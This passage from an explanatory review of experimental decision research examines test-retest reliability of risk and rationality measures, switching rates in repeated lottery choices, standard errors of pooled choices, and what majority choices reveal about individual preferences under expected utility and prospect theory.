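| fitted expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| violated independence | 32% | 25% |

Of these changes, only the fall in violations of independence was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.060). It is also hard to interpret, because each round had only one pair of choices that could reveal such a violation. Suppose that everyone followed expected utility but picked the wrong lottery 20% of the time. A person would violate independence by making a mistake in exactly one of the two choices, which has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the error rate fell to 15%, this would fall to 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%. Slightly more careful choices could therefore produce the whole change, but so could a few people giving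 up a real preference that violated independence. The pair also differed from the usual Allais problems, because neither choice included a sure payment and the two lotteries in each choice had the same average payout.

Average response times fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds. Dohmen and Gerasimou take this as a sign that subjects were discovering or forming their preferences. We would also expect response times to fall if subjects remembered their earlier answers or settled on a simple rule.

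Practice helped some subjects more than others. Subjects who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability were more consistent, and those who became consistent during the experiment had higher scores than those who did not. In the last round, 60% of the subjects still departed from expected utility in some way, though some did so only by postponing a choice.

### Difficulty of the task

If cognitive ability affects how consistently people choose, some apparent attitudes to risk may come from the difficulty of valuing a lottery. The economist Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) by comparing lotteries with riskless "mirrors". Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. The lottery pays whatever is in one randomly chosen box. The mirror pays the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50. Valuing the mirror requires similar arithmetic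 but involves no risk, so someone who understands it should value it at $2.50.

On average, Oprea's participants made similar errors with mirrors and lotteries. They valued a mirror too highly when few boxes contained money and too little when most did. Economists usually explain this pattern in lotteries by saying that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The participants who showed the pattern most strongly with mirrors also tended to show it with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind theories such as prospect theory comes from mistakes caused by complexity.

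In a published criticism, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) pointed out that about three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who had made none, the similarity between lotteries and mirrors largely disappeared. People who mistake a mirror for a lottery will value the two alike. The critics also objected to relying on averages, because a minority of confused participants can distort them. Suppose 70% of people value every mirror correctly and 30% give random answers between $0 and $25, which average $12.50. The average value of the $2.50 mirror is then 0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50, and that of a $22.50 mirror is $19.50. The group appears to overvalue the first mirror and undervalue the second, although most of its members value both correctly.

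Complexity could cause confusion about the instructions, so Oprea's explanation may still hold for some people despite the criticism. But if people who value mirrors correctly still show the pattern with lotteries, difficulty with the arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole reason.

### The measuring instrument

A person's measured risk attitude also depends on the task. Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students in Innsbruck four common tasks. In one, students collected boxes worth €0.50 each from a set of 100, knowing that one box hid a "bomb" that would destroy all their earnings if they collected it. In another, they picked one of six gambles, from a sure €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing. The third task was a list of choices between a gamble and various sure amounts, and the fourth was a list of choices between pairs of gambles.

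To compare the tasks, researchers convert each answer into a range for the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Someone who chooses an even chance of €6 or €15, one of the six gambles, should have a coefficient between about 0.6 and 1, assuming a power utility function that depends only on the prize. That person should collect no more than 28 boxes in the bomb task. If they collect 45, their coefficient in that task is about 0.2, and they appear much less cautious.

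The students' risk measures agreed in fewer than half of the comparisons between two tasks. They disagreed about as much as in simulations that drew each task's answer independently at random. Earlier studies do not establish how closely such measures usually agree, because the roughly 90 correlations Holzmeister and Stefan collected range from −0.33 to 0.86.

The students were nevertheless aware of the risks they took. After each task they rated how risky their decision was, and these ratings were significantly related to the risk attitudes inferred from their choices. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore argue that different tasks may bring out different preferences, so the disagreement between tasks is not simply inconsistency. The ratings are weaker evidence that those preferences are stable, because people can know that a choice is risky and still choose differently the next time.

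Measures of consistency have a similar problem. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) asked 148 people to divide money between themselves and their best friend at different exchange rates, and then to do it again. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. When people repeated the same version of the task, the reliability of Afriat's efficiency index was between 0.43 and 0.52. By the convention they used, a value below 0.5 is poor and one between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate.

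They also reanalysed five published datasets, where the index's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.50. It was 0.26 in the Berkeley budget experiment by Choi and colleagues. This figure comes from comparing two halves of each subject's choices. A score based on all 50 choices would be more reliable, but the usual correction for test length raises the figure only to about 0.41, which is still poor.

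Low reliability makes people look more different than they are. The variance of the observed scores is the variance of people's true scores plus the variance of the measurement error, and reliability is

true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Suppose a group's efficiency scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.4. The observed variance is 0.010, so the true variance is 0.4 × 0.010 = 0.004, and the true standard deviation is about 0.063. The observed spread is therefore almost 60% larger than the true one. Extreme scores are especially misleading. If the group's average is 0.90 and someone scores 0.70, our best guess for that person's next score is 0.90 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.82.

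A precise test can have low reliability if people's true scores differ little. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05 in two groups. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 in the first group, the reliability there is 0.0225/0.025 = 0.9. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.05 in the second, it is 0.0025/0.005 = 0.5. Nitsch and colleagues think their results mostly resemble the second group's, with most people so consistent that there is little true variation to measure.

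Unreliable scores also weaken correlations, which may be one reason why personal characteristics explain so little. If a perfectly measured trait has a correlation of 0.5 with people's true scores, it accounts for 25% of the variance in them. If the observed scores have a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32, and the trait appears to account for only 10%. Similarly, two risk tasks that measured the same attitude, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have a correlation of only 0.5. But noise is unlikely to explain all the disagreement between tasks. Holzmeister and Stefan cite two studies that still found substantial differences after allowing for measurement error.

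## Does a 70 per cent frequency mean divided people or undecided people?

When 70% of a group choose option A over option B, researchers can learn whether the group is divided or undecided by asking the same people again. If 70% always choose A and the rest always choose B, nobody will change their answer, but if each person has a 70% chance of choosing A, many people will change theirs.

### How many people should switch?

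Assume that p_i, person i's probability of choosing A, is the same both times and that the first answer does not affect the second. Person i can switch from A to B, with probability p_i(1 − p_i), or from B to A, with the same probability. The chance of a switch is therefore

2p_i(1 − p_i) = 2p_i − 2p_i².

The expected share of the group who switch is the average of this quantity over everyone. Since the average of p_i is P, the expected frequency of A,

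switching rate = 2P − 2 × (average of p_i²).

Let V be the variance of the individual probabilities, which is the average of (p_i − P)². This equals the average of p_i² minus P², so the average of p_i² is P² + V. Substituting gives

switching rate = 2P − 2(P² + V) = 2P(1 − P) − 2V.

When P is 0.7, the first term is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so 42% of people switch if everyone has a probability of 0.7. If 70% of people have a probability of 1 and the rest have a probability of 0, then V is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and nobody switches. If researchers observe that 25% switch, they can infer that V is (0.42 − 0.25)/2 = 0.085. The expected answers in these three cases are:

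| Answers on the two occasions | Everyone at 0.7 (V = 0) | In between (V = 0.085) | Perfectly divided (V = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 49% | 57.5% | 70% |
| B both times | 9% | 17.5% | 30% |
| One of each | 42% | 25% | 0% |

In all three cases, 70% choose A on each occasion because, on average, as many people switch from A to B as from B to A. A group's choice frequency can therefore be stable even when many members change their answers.

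The switching rate determines V, but not how the individual probabilities are distributed. V is 0.085 if about 28% of people always choose A, 12% always choose B and 60% choose A with probability 0.7. It is also 0.085 if half the people choose A with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.41. Asking each person a third time would help only a little. About 49% of people would be expected to choose A all three times in the first case and 52% in the second, so researchers would need thousands of participants to detect the difference reliably.

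Estimates of V from a single problem are also imprecise. If 25 out of 100 people switch, the 95% margin of error for the switching rate is about 8.5 percentage points. Even if the researchers knew that P was exactly 0.7, V could be from about 0.04 to 0.13.

### A test with 142 people

Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, compared predicted and observed switching in data from an experiment in Berlin. The 142 participants chose between two lotteries in each of 91 pairs, and faced the same pairs again about two weeks later. In the second session, the pairs appeared in reverse order and the two lotteries swapped positions on the screen. The lotteries had outcomes between a loss of 100 units and a gain of 100. Each participant received a fixed fee plus the outcome of one randomly selected choice.

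The group's choices were very stable, with the more popular lottery changing in only four of the 91 pairs. But the average participant changed just over 29% of their answers, and for 48 of the pairs, over 30% of the participants switched. These rates are typical of such experiments. Kovalenko and colleagues cite earlier studies with rates of 20% to 30%, and close to 50% for some tasks, which is the rate we would expect if everyone tossed a coin.

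Kovalenko and colleagues first assumed that everyone had the same probability of choosing a given lottery, and used the group's frequency in the first session as that probability. This sets V to 0, so the predicted switching rate is 2P(1 − P). The prediction was fairly accurate for pairs in which more than 75% of people chose the same lottery. When the group was more evenly split, fewer people switched than predicted, as we would expect if choice probabilities differed between people.

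Some of the agreement for the one-sided pairs was unavoidable. If 95% of people choose a lottery on each occasion, at most 10% can have switched, because no more than 5% can have moved in each direction. The prediction for identical people is 9.5%. That prediction could still have failed, because the switching rate would have been zero if the same 5% had chosen the less popular lottery both times.

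To allow for differences between people, Kovalenko and colleagues looked at how often each participant chose the more popular lottery. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all participants belonged to a single cluster (p = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷). They divided the participants into 103 "majoritarians", who chose the more popular lottery 76% of the time on average, and 39 "contrarians", who did so 61% of the time. This is a ratio of about 3 to 1. They then fitted these formulas to the switching rates, where P is the whole group's frequency for the more popular lottery:

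majoritarians: P + 0.6P(1 − P)

contrarians: P − 1.6P(1 − P)

With 73% of people in the first group and 27% in the second, V is about 0.95[P(1 − P)]². The formulas give these results:

| Frequency of the popular lottery | Majoritarians' probability | Contrarians' probability | Switching if everyone is alike | Switching with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.74 | 0.22 | 48% | 37% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 42% | 34% |
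| 90% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 18% | 16% |

The two-group model fitted the observed rates very well. For a lottery with a frequency of 70%, it implies a V of about 0.042, a fifth of the 0.21 expected for a perfectly divided group. People in this experiment therefore seem to have been much closer to undecided than to divided.

The good fit does not show that there were two types of people. Kovalenko and colleagues found that many combinations of group size and distance between the groups fitted equally well. For example, the groups could be the same size, with one group's probability P(1 − P) above P and the other's the same distance below it. V would then be [P(1 − P)]², almost the same as before. The switching rate depends only on P and V, so it would barely change. The 3 to 1 ratio came from the clustering, not from the switching rates.

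The formulas also imply a much larger gap between the two groups than their choices show. The implied average probabilities of choosing the more popular lottery are about 0.85 and 0.49, but participants in the two clusters chose it 76% and 61% of the time. Much of the variance must therefore come from other differences between people. For instance, some may have preferred safer lotteries, whether or not these were popular.

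"Contrarian" is a misleading name for people who sided with the majority 61% of the time. Someone who chose at random would do so about half the time, so many of the contrarians may just have chosen more randomly than the majoritarians. Kovalenko and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with random choice to each group. The parameter for how strongly choices followed differences in value was 0.41 for majoritarians and 0.08 for contrarians. The groups also differed in other parameters, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the contrarians' choices depended less on what the lotteries offered.

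Researchers who have only one answer from each person cannot estimate V, so they have to make assumptions about how people differ. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, tested several such assumptions with data on the common ratio effect. None of the assumptions that would have made the group data informative held up.

### People who vary their answers on purpose

Kovalenko and colleagues interpret the switching as support for quantum decision theory, which treats choice as inherently random. But the formula for the switching rate does not depend on why people are undecided. They may make mistakes, their tastes may vary from day to day, or they may want to give different answers.

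Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people vary their answers deliberately. They gave 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. In the first part of the experiment, each question appeared three times in the same form, separated by other questions, and the students did not know it would be repeated. Later the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would repeat. The computer selected one of all these choices at random for payment.

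Four of the questions were hard, in the sense that neither lottery was clearly better. In one of them, students chose between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that was equally likely to pay 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens. A token was worth 5 cents. The results were:

| | Repetitions far apart | Repetitions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Students who varied their answer to at least one question | 90% | 71% |
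| Students who varied their answer to a given hard question | 39% to 51% | 33% to 48% |
| Median time for the first, second and third answers to hard questions | 10, 7 and 6 seconds | 7, 2 and 2 seconds |

Hardly anyone varied their answers when one lottery was clearly better.

The 90% figure overstates how inconsistent the students were, because it includes anyone who varied on even one question. When someone gives both answers over three repetitions, two of the three pairs of answers differ, so multiplying the share of students who varied on a question by 2/3 gives the average switching rate between two repetitions. For the hard questions repeated far apart, this rate was between 26% and 34%, similar to the 29% in the Berlin experiment.

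When students answered the same question several times in a row, they took about 2 seconds for the second and third answers, roughly the time it takes to move the mouse and click, so they were probably not evaluating the lotteries again. In a final questionnaire, 41 of the 52 students who had varied their answers in a row (79%) gave reasons that showed they had done so deliberately, and another 12% said they had changed their minds. Most of those who did it deliberately mentioned the riskiness of the lotteries or spreading their risk.

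The questionnaire asked students why they had given different answers, which may have encouraged them to find a reason afterwards. Some may also have taken the announced repetitions as a hint to vary their answers. But 29% of the students chose at least once to have the computer flip a coin between the two lotteries, even though this cost them a token, so some of them apparently wanted to randomise. When Agranov and Ortoleva gave 26 students at the California Institute of Technology one hard question three times in a row for ten times as much money, half of them still varied their answers.

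Someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to vary their answers to a repeated question. When only one answer will count, varying them is like flipping a coin between lotteries A and B. The coin flip has an expected utility of ½EU(A) + ½EU(B), which cannot be higher than that of the better lottery. A person who strictly prefers the coin flip to both lotteries therefore violates the independence axiom. Students who varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row were somewhat more likely to give Allais-type answers, which also violate the axiom, though the correlation was only 0.22.

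Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that the students varied their answers mainly because they wanted to randomise. Of the 80 students, 61% varied their answers both when the repetitions were consecutive and when they were far apart. Another 23% did so only when the repetitions were far apart, as we would expect from occasional mistakes or changing tastes. The conclusion depends on tastes staying the same between consecutive repetitions, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data cannot rule out random changes in taste even then.

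Deliberate variation can make the formula for the switching rate useless. Suppose everyone is undecided between A and B and deliberately chooses each once. Half the answers are A and everyone switches, whereas identical people who chose independently would switch 50% of the time. The formula then gives a V of (0.50 − 1)/2 = −0.25, but a variance cannot be negative. When the switching rate is clearly higher than 2P(1 − P), people's two answers cannot be independent draws with fixed probabilities.

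### Memory, learning and drift

Other violations of the assumptions are harder to notice because they give plausible values of V. Suppose that everyone has a probability of 0.7 of choosing A, but 40% of people remember their first answer and repeat it. Only the other 60% can switch, so the switching rate is 0.6 × 42%, or about 25%. A researcher who ignored memory would conclude that V was about 0.085, although everyone had the same probability of choosing A.

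Drift has the opposite effect, making the estimate of V too low. Suppose that on both occasions 70% of people are certain they want A and the rest are certain they want B, but 12.5% of the group change from A to B between the sessions and another 12.5% change from B to A. The switching rate is again 25% and the estimate of V is 0.085, but the true variance is 0.21 on each occasion because nobody is undecided when they choose.

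More generally, if person i's probability changes from p_i to q_i and the group's average stays the same, the expected switching rate is

2P(1 − P) − 2 × (covariance of p_i and q_i).

The covariance measures how far differences between people persist from one occasion to the next. Researchers who estimate V from the switching rate are therefore estimating only lasting differences, provided that people do not simply repeat answers they remember.

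Learning may change the group's choice frequencies if it affects many people in the same way. If everyone's probability of choosing A rises from 0.7 to 0.8, we expect 24% of people to switch to A (0.3 × 0.8) and 14% to switch away from it (0.7 × 0.2), for a total of 38%. The majority choices in the Berlin experiment were stable, which suggests that there was little common learning, but individual probabilities may still have drifted in opposite directions.

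Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are in practice. In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) reanalysed an experiment by Regenwetter and two colleagues in which 18 people chose between the same gambles 20 times. For each person, he counted how many answers to ten pairs of gambles differed between any two repetitions. If people's probabilities are fixed and their answers independent, the order of the repetitions does not matter. He therefore compared the results with 100,000 random reorderings of each person's answers.

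For 15 of the 18 people, answers differed more when the repetitions were further apart. Eight people's answers departed significantly from the assumptions on at least one of two tests, whereas Birnbaum expected about one person to fail each test by chance. One person's first three or four sets of answers resembled one another much more than they resembled the later ones. This looks like drift, but remembering recent answers would produce a similar pattern.

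Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the original experiment. It had included other choices to make the repetitions harder to recognise, and a pair could not reappear until at least 24 choices later. They also pointed out that Birnbaum had analysed only one of three sets of gambles, and that his results did not replicate for the same people in the other two.

Cha and colleagues used a different test, which counts how often a person's answer changes from one presentation of a pair to the next. If the person chooses one of the gambles with a fixed probability θ, the answer changes between consecutive presentations with probability 2θ(1 − θ). Twenty presentations give 19 opportunities to change, so the expected number of changes is 38θ(1 − θ). Of the 540 tests, one for each person and pair of gambles, about 3% were significant, which is no more than we would expect by chance.

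This test is poor at detecting moderate drift. When θ is 0.7, the expected number of changes is about 8, and Cha and colleagues' margin of error is about 4 in either direction. Suppose someone chooses a gamble with probability 0.9 in the first ten presentations and 0.5 in the last ten. The expected number of changes is then about 6.6, well within that margin. Cha and colleagues' results therefore make large violations unlikely but do not rule out gradual drift. Birnbaum's evidence for drift is weaker because it was not replicated in the other two sets.

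### The standard error of pooled choices

Researchers often pool several choices from each participant and report a single frequency. If they treat all the choices as independent, they overestimate how precisely they have measured the population's frequency, even if each person's answers are independent draws with a fixed probability.

Suppose a researcher draws n people at random, gives each of them the same problem m times, and scores each choice 1 for A and 0 for B. Before we know which person we have drawn, the variance of a single score is P(1 − P). The chance that two choices by the same person are both A is the average of p_i², which is P² + V, so the covariance of the two scores is (P² + V) − P² = V.

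One person's m scores contain m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so their sum has a variance of mP(1 − P) + m(m − 1)V. The pooled frequency is the total for all n people divided by nm. To get its variance, we multiply the variance for one person by n and divide by (nm)²:

variance of the pooled frequency = [P(1 − P) + (m − 1)V] / (nm).

For 50 people who make ten choices each, with P = 0.7 and V = 0.085, the variance of the observed frequency is (0.21 + 9 × 0.085)/500 = 0.00195, so the standard error is 0.044. Treating the 500 choices as independent would give a standard error of only √(0.21/500) = 0.020. The 500 choices are about as informative as one choice from each of 108 people.

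With the smaller standard error, the researcher would report a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 74% around an observed 70%, instead of the correct 61% to 79%. A significance test at the 5% level would reject a true hypothesis about P roughly 36% of the time.

More repetitions do little to make the estimate more precise. As m grows, the variance approaches V/n, so the standard error for 50 people cannot fall below 0.041. Asking 500 people once each would reduce it to 0.020. Repetitions are useful for learning about V and about individuals, but a precise estimate of the population's frequency requires more people.

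A simple way to get the right standard error is to calculate how often each person chose A and treat the 50 frequencies as the data. Their expected variance in this example is 0.0975, so the standard error is √(0.0975/50), which is again 0.044. The variance is slightly larger than V because ten choices give only an imperfect estimate of each person's probability.

If the researcher wants to know only about these 50 people, the differences between them no longer add sampling error. The only uncertainty comes from how each person happened to choose. The variance is then [P(1 − P) − V]/(nm) = 0.125/500, which gives a standard error of 0.016. In this case, treating the choices as independent draws with a common probability slightly overstates the uncertainty.

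## What can majority choices show about any one person?

Kahneman and Tversky's case against expected utility rests largely on pairs of majority choices that no expected-utility maximiser would make together. Since the two majorities may not be the same people, the percentages only set limits on how many people made both choices.

### Limits from two percentages

In Problem 1 of *Prospect Theory*, people chose between 2,400 for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In Problem 2, they chose between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400. Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so the pair is a common consequence problem. In Problem 1, 82% took the sure 2,400, and in Problem 2, 83% took the chance of 2,500.

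Let a and b be the shares who made the majority choice in the first and second problem, and t the share who did so in both. Everyone then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Majority choice in second problem | Minority choice in second problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice in first problem | t | a − t | a |
| Minority choice in first problem | b − t | 1 − a − b + t | 1 − a |

None of these shares can be negative, so t is no larger than a or b and no smaller than a + b − 1. With majorities of 82% and 83%, between 65% and 82% of people made both majority choices.

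People who made the minority choice both times also violate expected utility, in the opposite direction. The total share of violators is therefore t + (1 − a − b + t), or 1 − a − b + 2t. When a + b is at least 1, putting in the smallest and largest possible t gives

a + b − 1 ≤ share of violators ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

In *Are you an exception to your favorite decision theory?*, Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang calculated these limits for Kahneman and Tversky's problems. In Problems 1 and 2, between 65% and 99% of people violate expected utility. In Problems 3 and 4, the common ratio problem, the majorities were 80% and 65%, and the range is 45% to 85%.

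Problems 1 and 2 thus show that most people violated the theory, even on the least favourable assumption, but Problems 3 and 4 do not show this. The upper limits are not very plausible, because they require many people to violate the theory in the unusual direction. For 99% of people to have violated it in Problems 1 and 2, 17% would have to reject the sure 2,400 in the first problem and then choose the safer option in the second.

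Slim majorities show very little about any one person. If 55% of people make each of two choices that together violate expected utility, as few as 10% may have made both, and the other 90% may all be consistent with expected utility.

### Twelve effects at once

Kahneman and Tversky described several other effects besides violations of independence. In the reflection effect, people reverse their preference when gains become losses. In the isolation effect, they choose differently when the same final outcomes come in a different form. Regenwetter and colleagues listed twelve pairs of problems and counted a person as showing an effect if they made the majority choice in both problems or in neither. The formula above gives these limits:

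| Effect | Problems | Majorities | People who show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais paradox | 1 and 2 | 82%, 83% | 65–99% |
| Allais paradox | 3 and 4 | 80%, 65% | 45–85% |
| Certainty effect | 5 and 6 | 78%, 67% | 45–89% |
| Possibility effect | 7 and 8 | 86%, 73% | 59–87% |
| Reflection | 3 and 3′ | 80%, 92% | 72–88% |
| Reflection | 4 and 4′ | 65%, 58% | 23–93% |
| Reflection | 7 and 7′ | 86%, 92% | 78–94% |
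| Reflection | 8 and 8′ | 73%, 70% | 43–97% |
| Isolation | 4 and 10 | 65%, 78% | 43–87% |
| Isolation | 11 and 12 | 84%, 69% | 53–85% |
| Gains and losses | 13 and 13′ | 82%, 70% | 52–88% |
| Probability weighting | 14 and 14′ | 72%, 83% | 55–89% |

Nobody can show all twelve effects without showing the rarest one, so the smallest upper limit is also a limit on the whole set. Regenwetter and colleagues put it at 77%, their upper limit for Problems 4 and 4′. That figure seems to be a slip, because the formula gives 93% for this pair. (They also have 57–88% for Problems 4 and 10. The other ten rows agree.)

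Their conclusion that at most 77% of people show every effect is still true, but the actual limit is lower. Someone who shows every effect in the direction Kahneman and Tversky described must have made the majority choice in every problem, and only 58% did so in Problem 4′, a choice between a 25% chance of losing 3,000 and a 20% chance of losing 4,000. Including people who show effects in the opposite direction raises the limit only to 66%. Problems 3, 4, 3′, 4′ and 10 are linked through shared pairs, so these people must have made the minority choice in all five, and only 8% did so in Problem 3′.

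At the other extreme, it's possible that nobody shows all twelve effects. Even if each effect is as common as the table allows, 1% of people fail to show the first, 15% the second, and so on. These shares add up to 119%, so everyone could fail to show at least one effect.

The average number of effects per person is easier to determine because it equals the sum of the twelve shares, however the effects overlap across people. It must be between 6.3 and 10.8, so a typical person may show most of the effects even if no one shows them all.

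Regenwetter and colleagues compare descriptions of how "people" decide with Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. After reading a description of a woman called Linda, many participants judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She cannot be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, people who show every effect on a list cannot outnumber those who show any one of them.

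The same reasoning applies to the "fourfold pattern" in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper on cumulative prospect theory, their revised theory. According to this pattern, people take risks to win unlikely gains and to avoid likely losses, but avoid risks when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. Regenwetter and colleagues suppose that the four parts hold for 78%, 87%, 88% and 80% of people, in line with the percentages in the 1992 paper. The exceptions to each part (22%, 13%, 12% and 20%) then add up to at most 67% of people, so at least 33% fit the whole pattern. At most 78% can fit it, because that is the smallest of the four shares. If the four parts were statistically independent, the share would be 0.78 × 0.87 × 0.88 × 0.80, or about 48%. One of Tversky and Kahneman's participants reversed two parts of the pattern, taking the risky option in only 16% of the choices involving unlikely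 gains and in 80% of those involving unlikely losses.

### What answers from the same people add

For a single pair of problems, counting the people in each of the four groups shows how many violated expected utility. The Japanese twin study counted them this way and found that 56% were violators. Its two majorities alone would have shown only that the figure was between 43% and 91%. Knowing only that most participants were violators, as Kahneman and Tversky reported for some of their problems, helps less. It would raise the lower limit for Problems 3 and 4 from 45% to 50% and would not narrow the range for Problems 1 and 2.

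Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper included some individual counts. *Four Internal Inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman’s (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory Article* points out that about half of the participants in each of two studies violated independence. The figure was 46% among Stanford students. These counts support the claim that violations are common, but about half of the participants gave answers that satisfied the axiom.

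To learn how many people show every effect on a list, researchers have to give the same people all the problems. Ido Erev and colleagues did this for 14 effects in a 2017 study. In their sample, 33% of people showed their version of the Allais paradox, 63% were averse to ambiguity and 67% were averse to losses. Many of the correlations between the effects were close to zero. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that if all 14 effects were independent, only 0.066% of people, or about one in 1,500, would show every one. They do not claim this is the true figure, but because only 33% showed the Allais paradox, at least two thirds of people did not show all 14.

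One answer to each problem is still not enough if people make mistakes. The table of twelve effects uses 19 different problems. Suppose that everyone prefers the majority option in all of them but picks the other option by mistake 10% of the time, independently in each problem. Only about 14% of people (0.9¹⁹) would give the majority answer to all 19. Counting those people would greatly understate how many had the majority preferences, so researchers would also need to give each person the same problems more than once to estimate the error rates.

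The psychologist David Kellen raised a similar objection, using a 2008 study by Michael Birnbaum. Birnbaum had compared the majority choices in ten problems with the predictions of a rival to prospect theory. The smallest majority was 57%, so at most 57% of people made all the predicted choices. Kellen assumed that everyone errs 30% of the time. If q is the share who really prefer the predicted option, the expected frequency is

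0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.57,

which gives a q of about 68%. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Reply to Commentaries*, accept the calculation but reply that an error rate of 70% would lower the share to about a third. That is a weak answer, since people with such an error rate would choose against their own preference most of the time. A better one is that Kellen's assumption cannot hold for all ten problems. If everyone errs 30% of the time, no majority can be expected to exceed 70%, but three of Birnbaum's were 73%, 74% and 94%.

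Noise can also make majorities more informative. If everyone in a group has the same preference and errs less than half the time, the majority choice reveals that preference, given enough answers. The same is true of one person's repeated answers to a problem if that person's preference stays fixed. In both cases, the researcher has to know or assume that there is only one preference.

### Three common ways of testing a theory

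*The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* extends this criticism to three common practices: counting the choices that fit a theory, matching majority choices to the theory's predictions, and counting significant differences between conditions. Regenwetter and Robinson argue that these practices invite two errors. One is sweeping generalisation, or applying a general pattern to each individual. The other is the fallacy of composition, or assuming that what holds for the parts must hold for the whole.

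A small example shows why the first two practices fail. Ten people each answer ten problems, and each departs from a theory's predictions in exactly one problem, a different one for each person. The theory predicts 90 of the 100 choices correctly and matches a nine-to-one majority in every problem, yet nobody makes all ten of the choices it predicts.

When researchers count significant differences, the theory they are testing often doesn't imply a prediction for each problem. One such theory is the hypothesis that people give small probabilities too much weight. Someone who treats a 10% chance as 15%, and whose utility is the square root of the money, values 3 for sure at 1.73 and a 10% chance of 32 at 0.15 × 5.66 = 0.85. That person refuses the gamble despite overweighting the probability. Someone else may treat 10% as only 8% and still accept, if they value large prizes highly enough. The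 hypothesis restricts which answers can occur together across several problems, but it doesn't determine the answer to this one. A significant difference between two conditions also shows only that more people moved in one direction than in the other.

Adding participants only makes the percentages more precise, so Regenwetter and Robinson warn that a successful replication can make researchers more confident in a conclusion that does not follow from the data.

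Their alternative starts by listing every pattern of preferences that a hypothesis allows one person to have across all the problems, including patterns that come from different utility functions. People may differ in which listed pattern they have, and the same person may have different ones on different occasions. The hypothesis fits if some mixture of the listed patterns could produce the observed choice frequencies. The test assumes nothing about how common each pattern is, but it is still demanding when the list leaves out many patterns.

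### When a group appears to follow a different theory

Pooling people's choices can exaggerate how many of them fit a theory. It can also make people who all satisfy one theory collectively appear to satisfy a competing one, as Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) show in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example based on a snack experiment. KitKat was chosen over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. In a Fechner model, a bigger utility advantage makes a choice more likely. If these percentages were one person's choice probabilities in such a model, KitKat would have a bigger advantage over fruit snacks than over M&M's, so the person should choose it over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. Because the actual figure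 was only 61%, a researcher might conclude that people find KitKat and fruit snacks hard to compare and often choose wrongly.

But four groups of people who never make mistakes could produce the same figures:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
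| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

KitKat beats M&M's for 58 + 23 + 3 = 84% of these people, M&M's beat fruit snacks for 58%, and KitKat beats fruit snacks for 58 + 3 = 61%. Each person follows a fixed ranking, but the group's choices look like those of a single person who has trouble with one of the comparisons. A policy to make that comparison easier would not help any of them.

These groups are hypothetical, and the real participants may have been less certain. Si then tested both explanations on the full snack data and on an experiment about judging the similarity of images. In both, differences between people accounted for more of the actual choices than difficulty did. The explanation based on differences between people was also inconsistent with more of the randomly generated data, so its better fit was not due to greater flexibility.

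Group frequencies can still rule out some explanations. Suppose 90% of participants choose A over B, 90% choose B over C, and only 60% choose A over C. If everyone has a fixed ranking, anyone who prefers C to A must also prefer B to A or C to B. At most 10% + 10% = 20% of participants do, so at least 80% should choose A over C. Si shows that these figures are also impossible if people choose noisily, as long as each person's choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility. From these figures, the researcher could infer that some comparisons are harder than others without knowing anything about any particular participant.

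Pooling one person's choices across different types of trial can also mislead. If someone always chooses the left option in one type of trial and the right option in another, an average over both types makes them look undecided. In a 2016 letter, Davis-Stober and colleagues raised this objection to an experiment on perceptual judgements in which people had appeared to violate rational choice, partly through cycles in their majority choices. They argued that the violations came from combining different types of trial, and that people might have valued each option without regard to its competitor. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) called this analysis misleading and presented further evidence for their original finding, but agreed that the issue was potentially important. An example of how pooling could have caused a particular result does not establish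 that it did, because that depends on the data.

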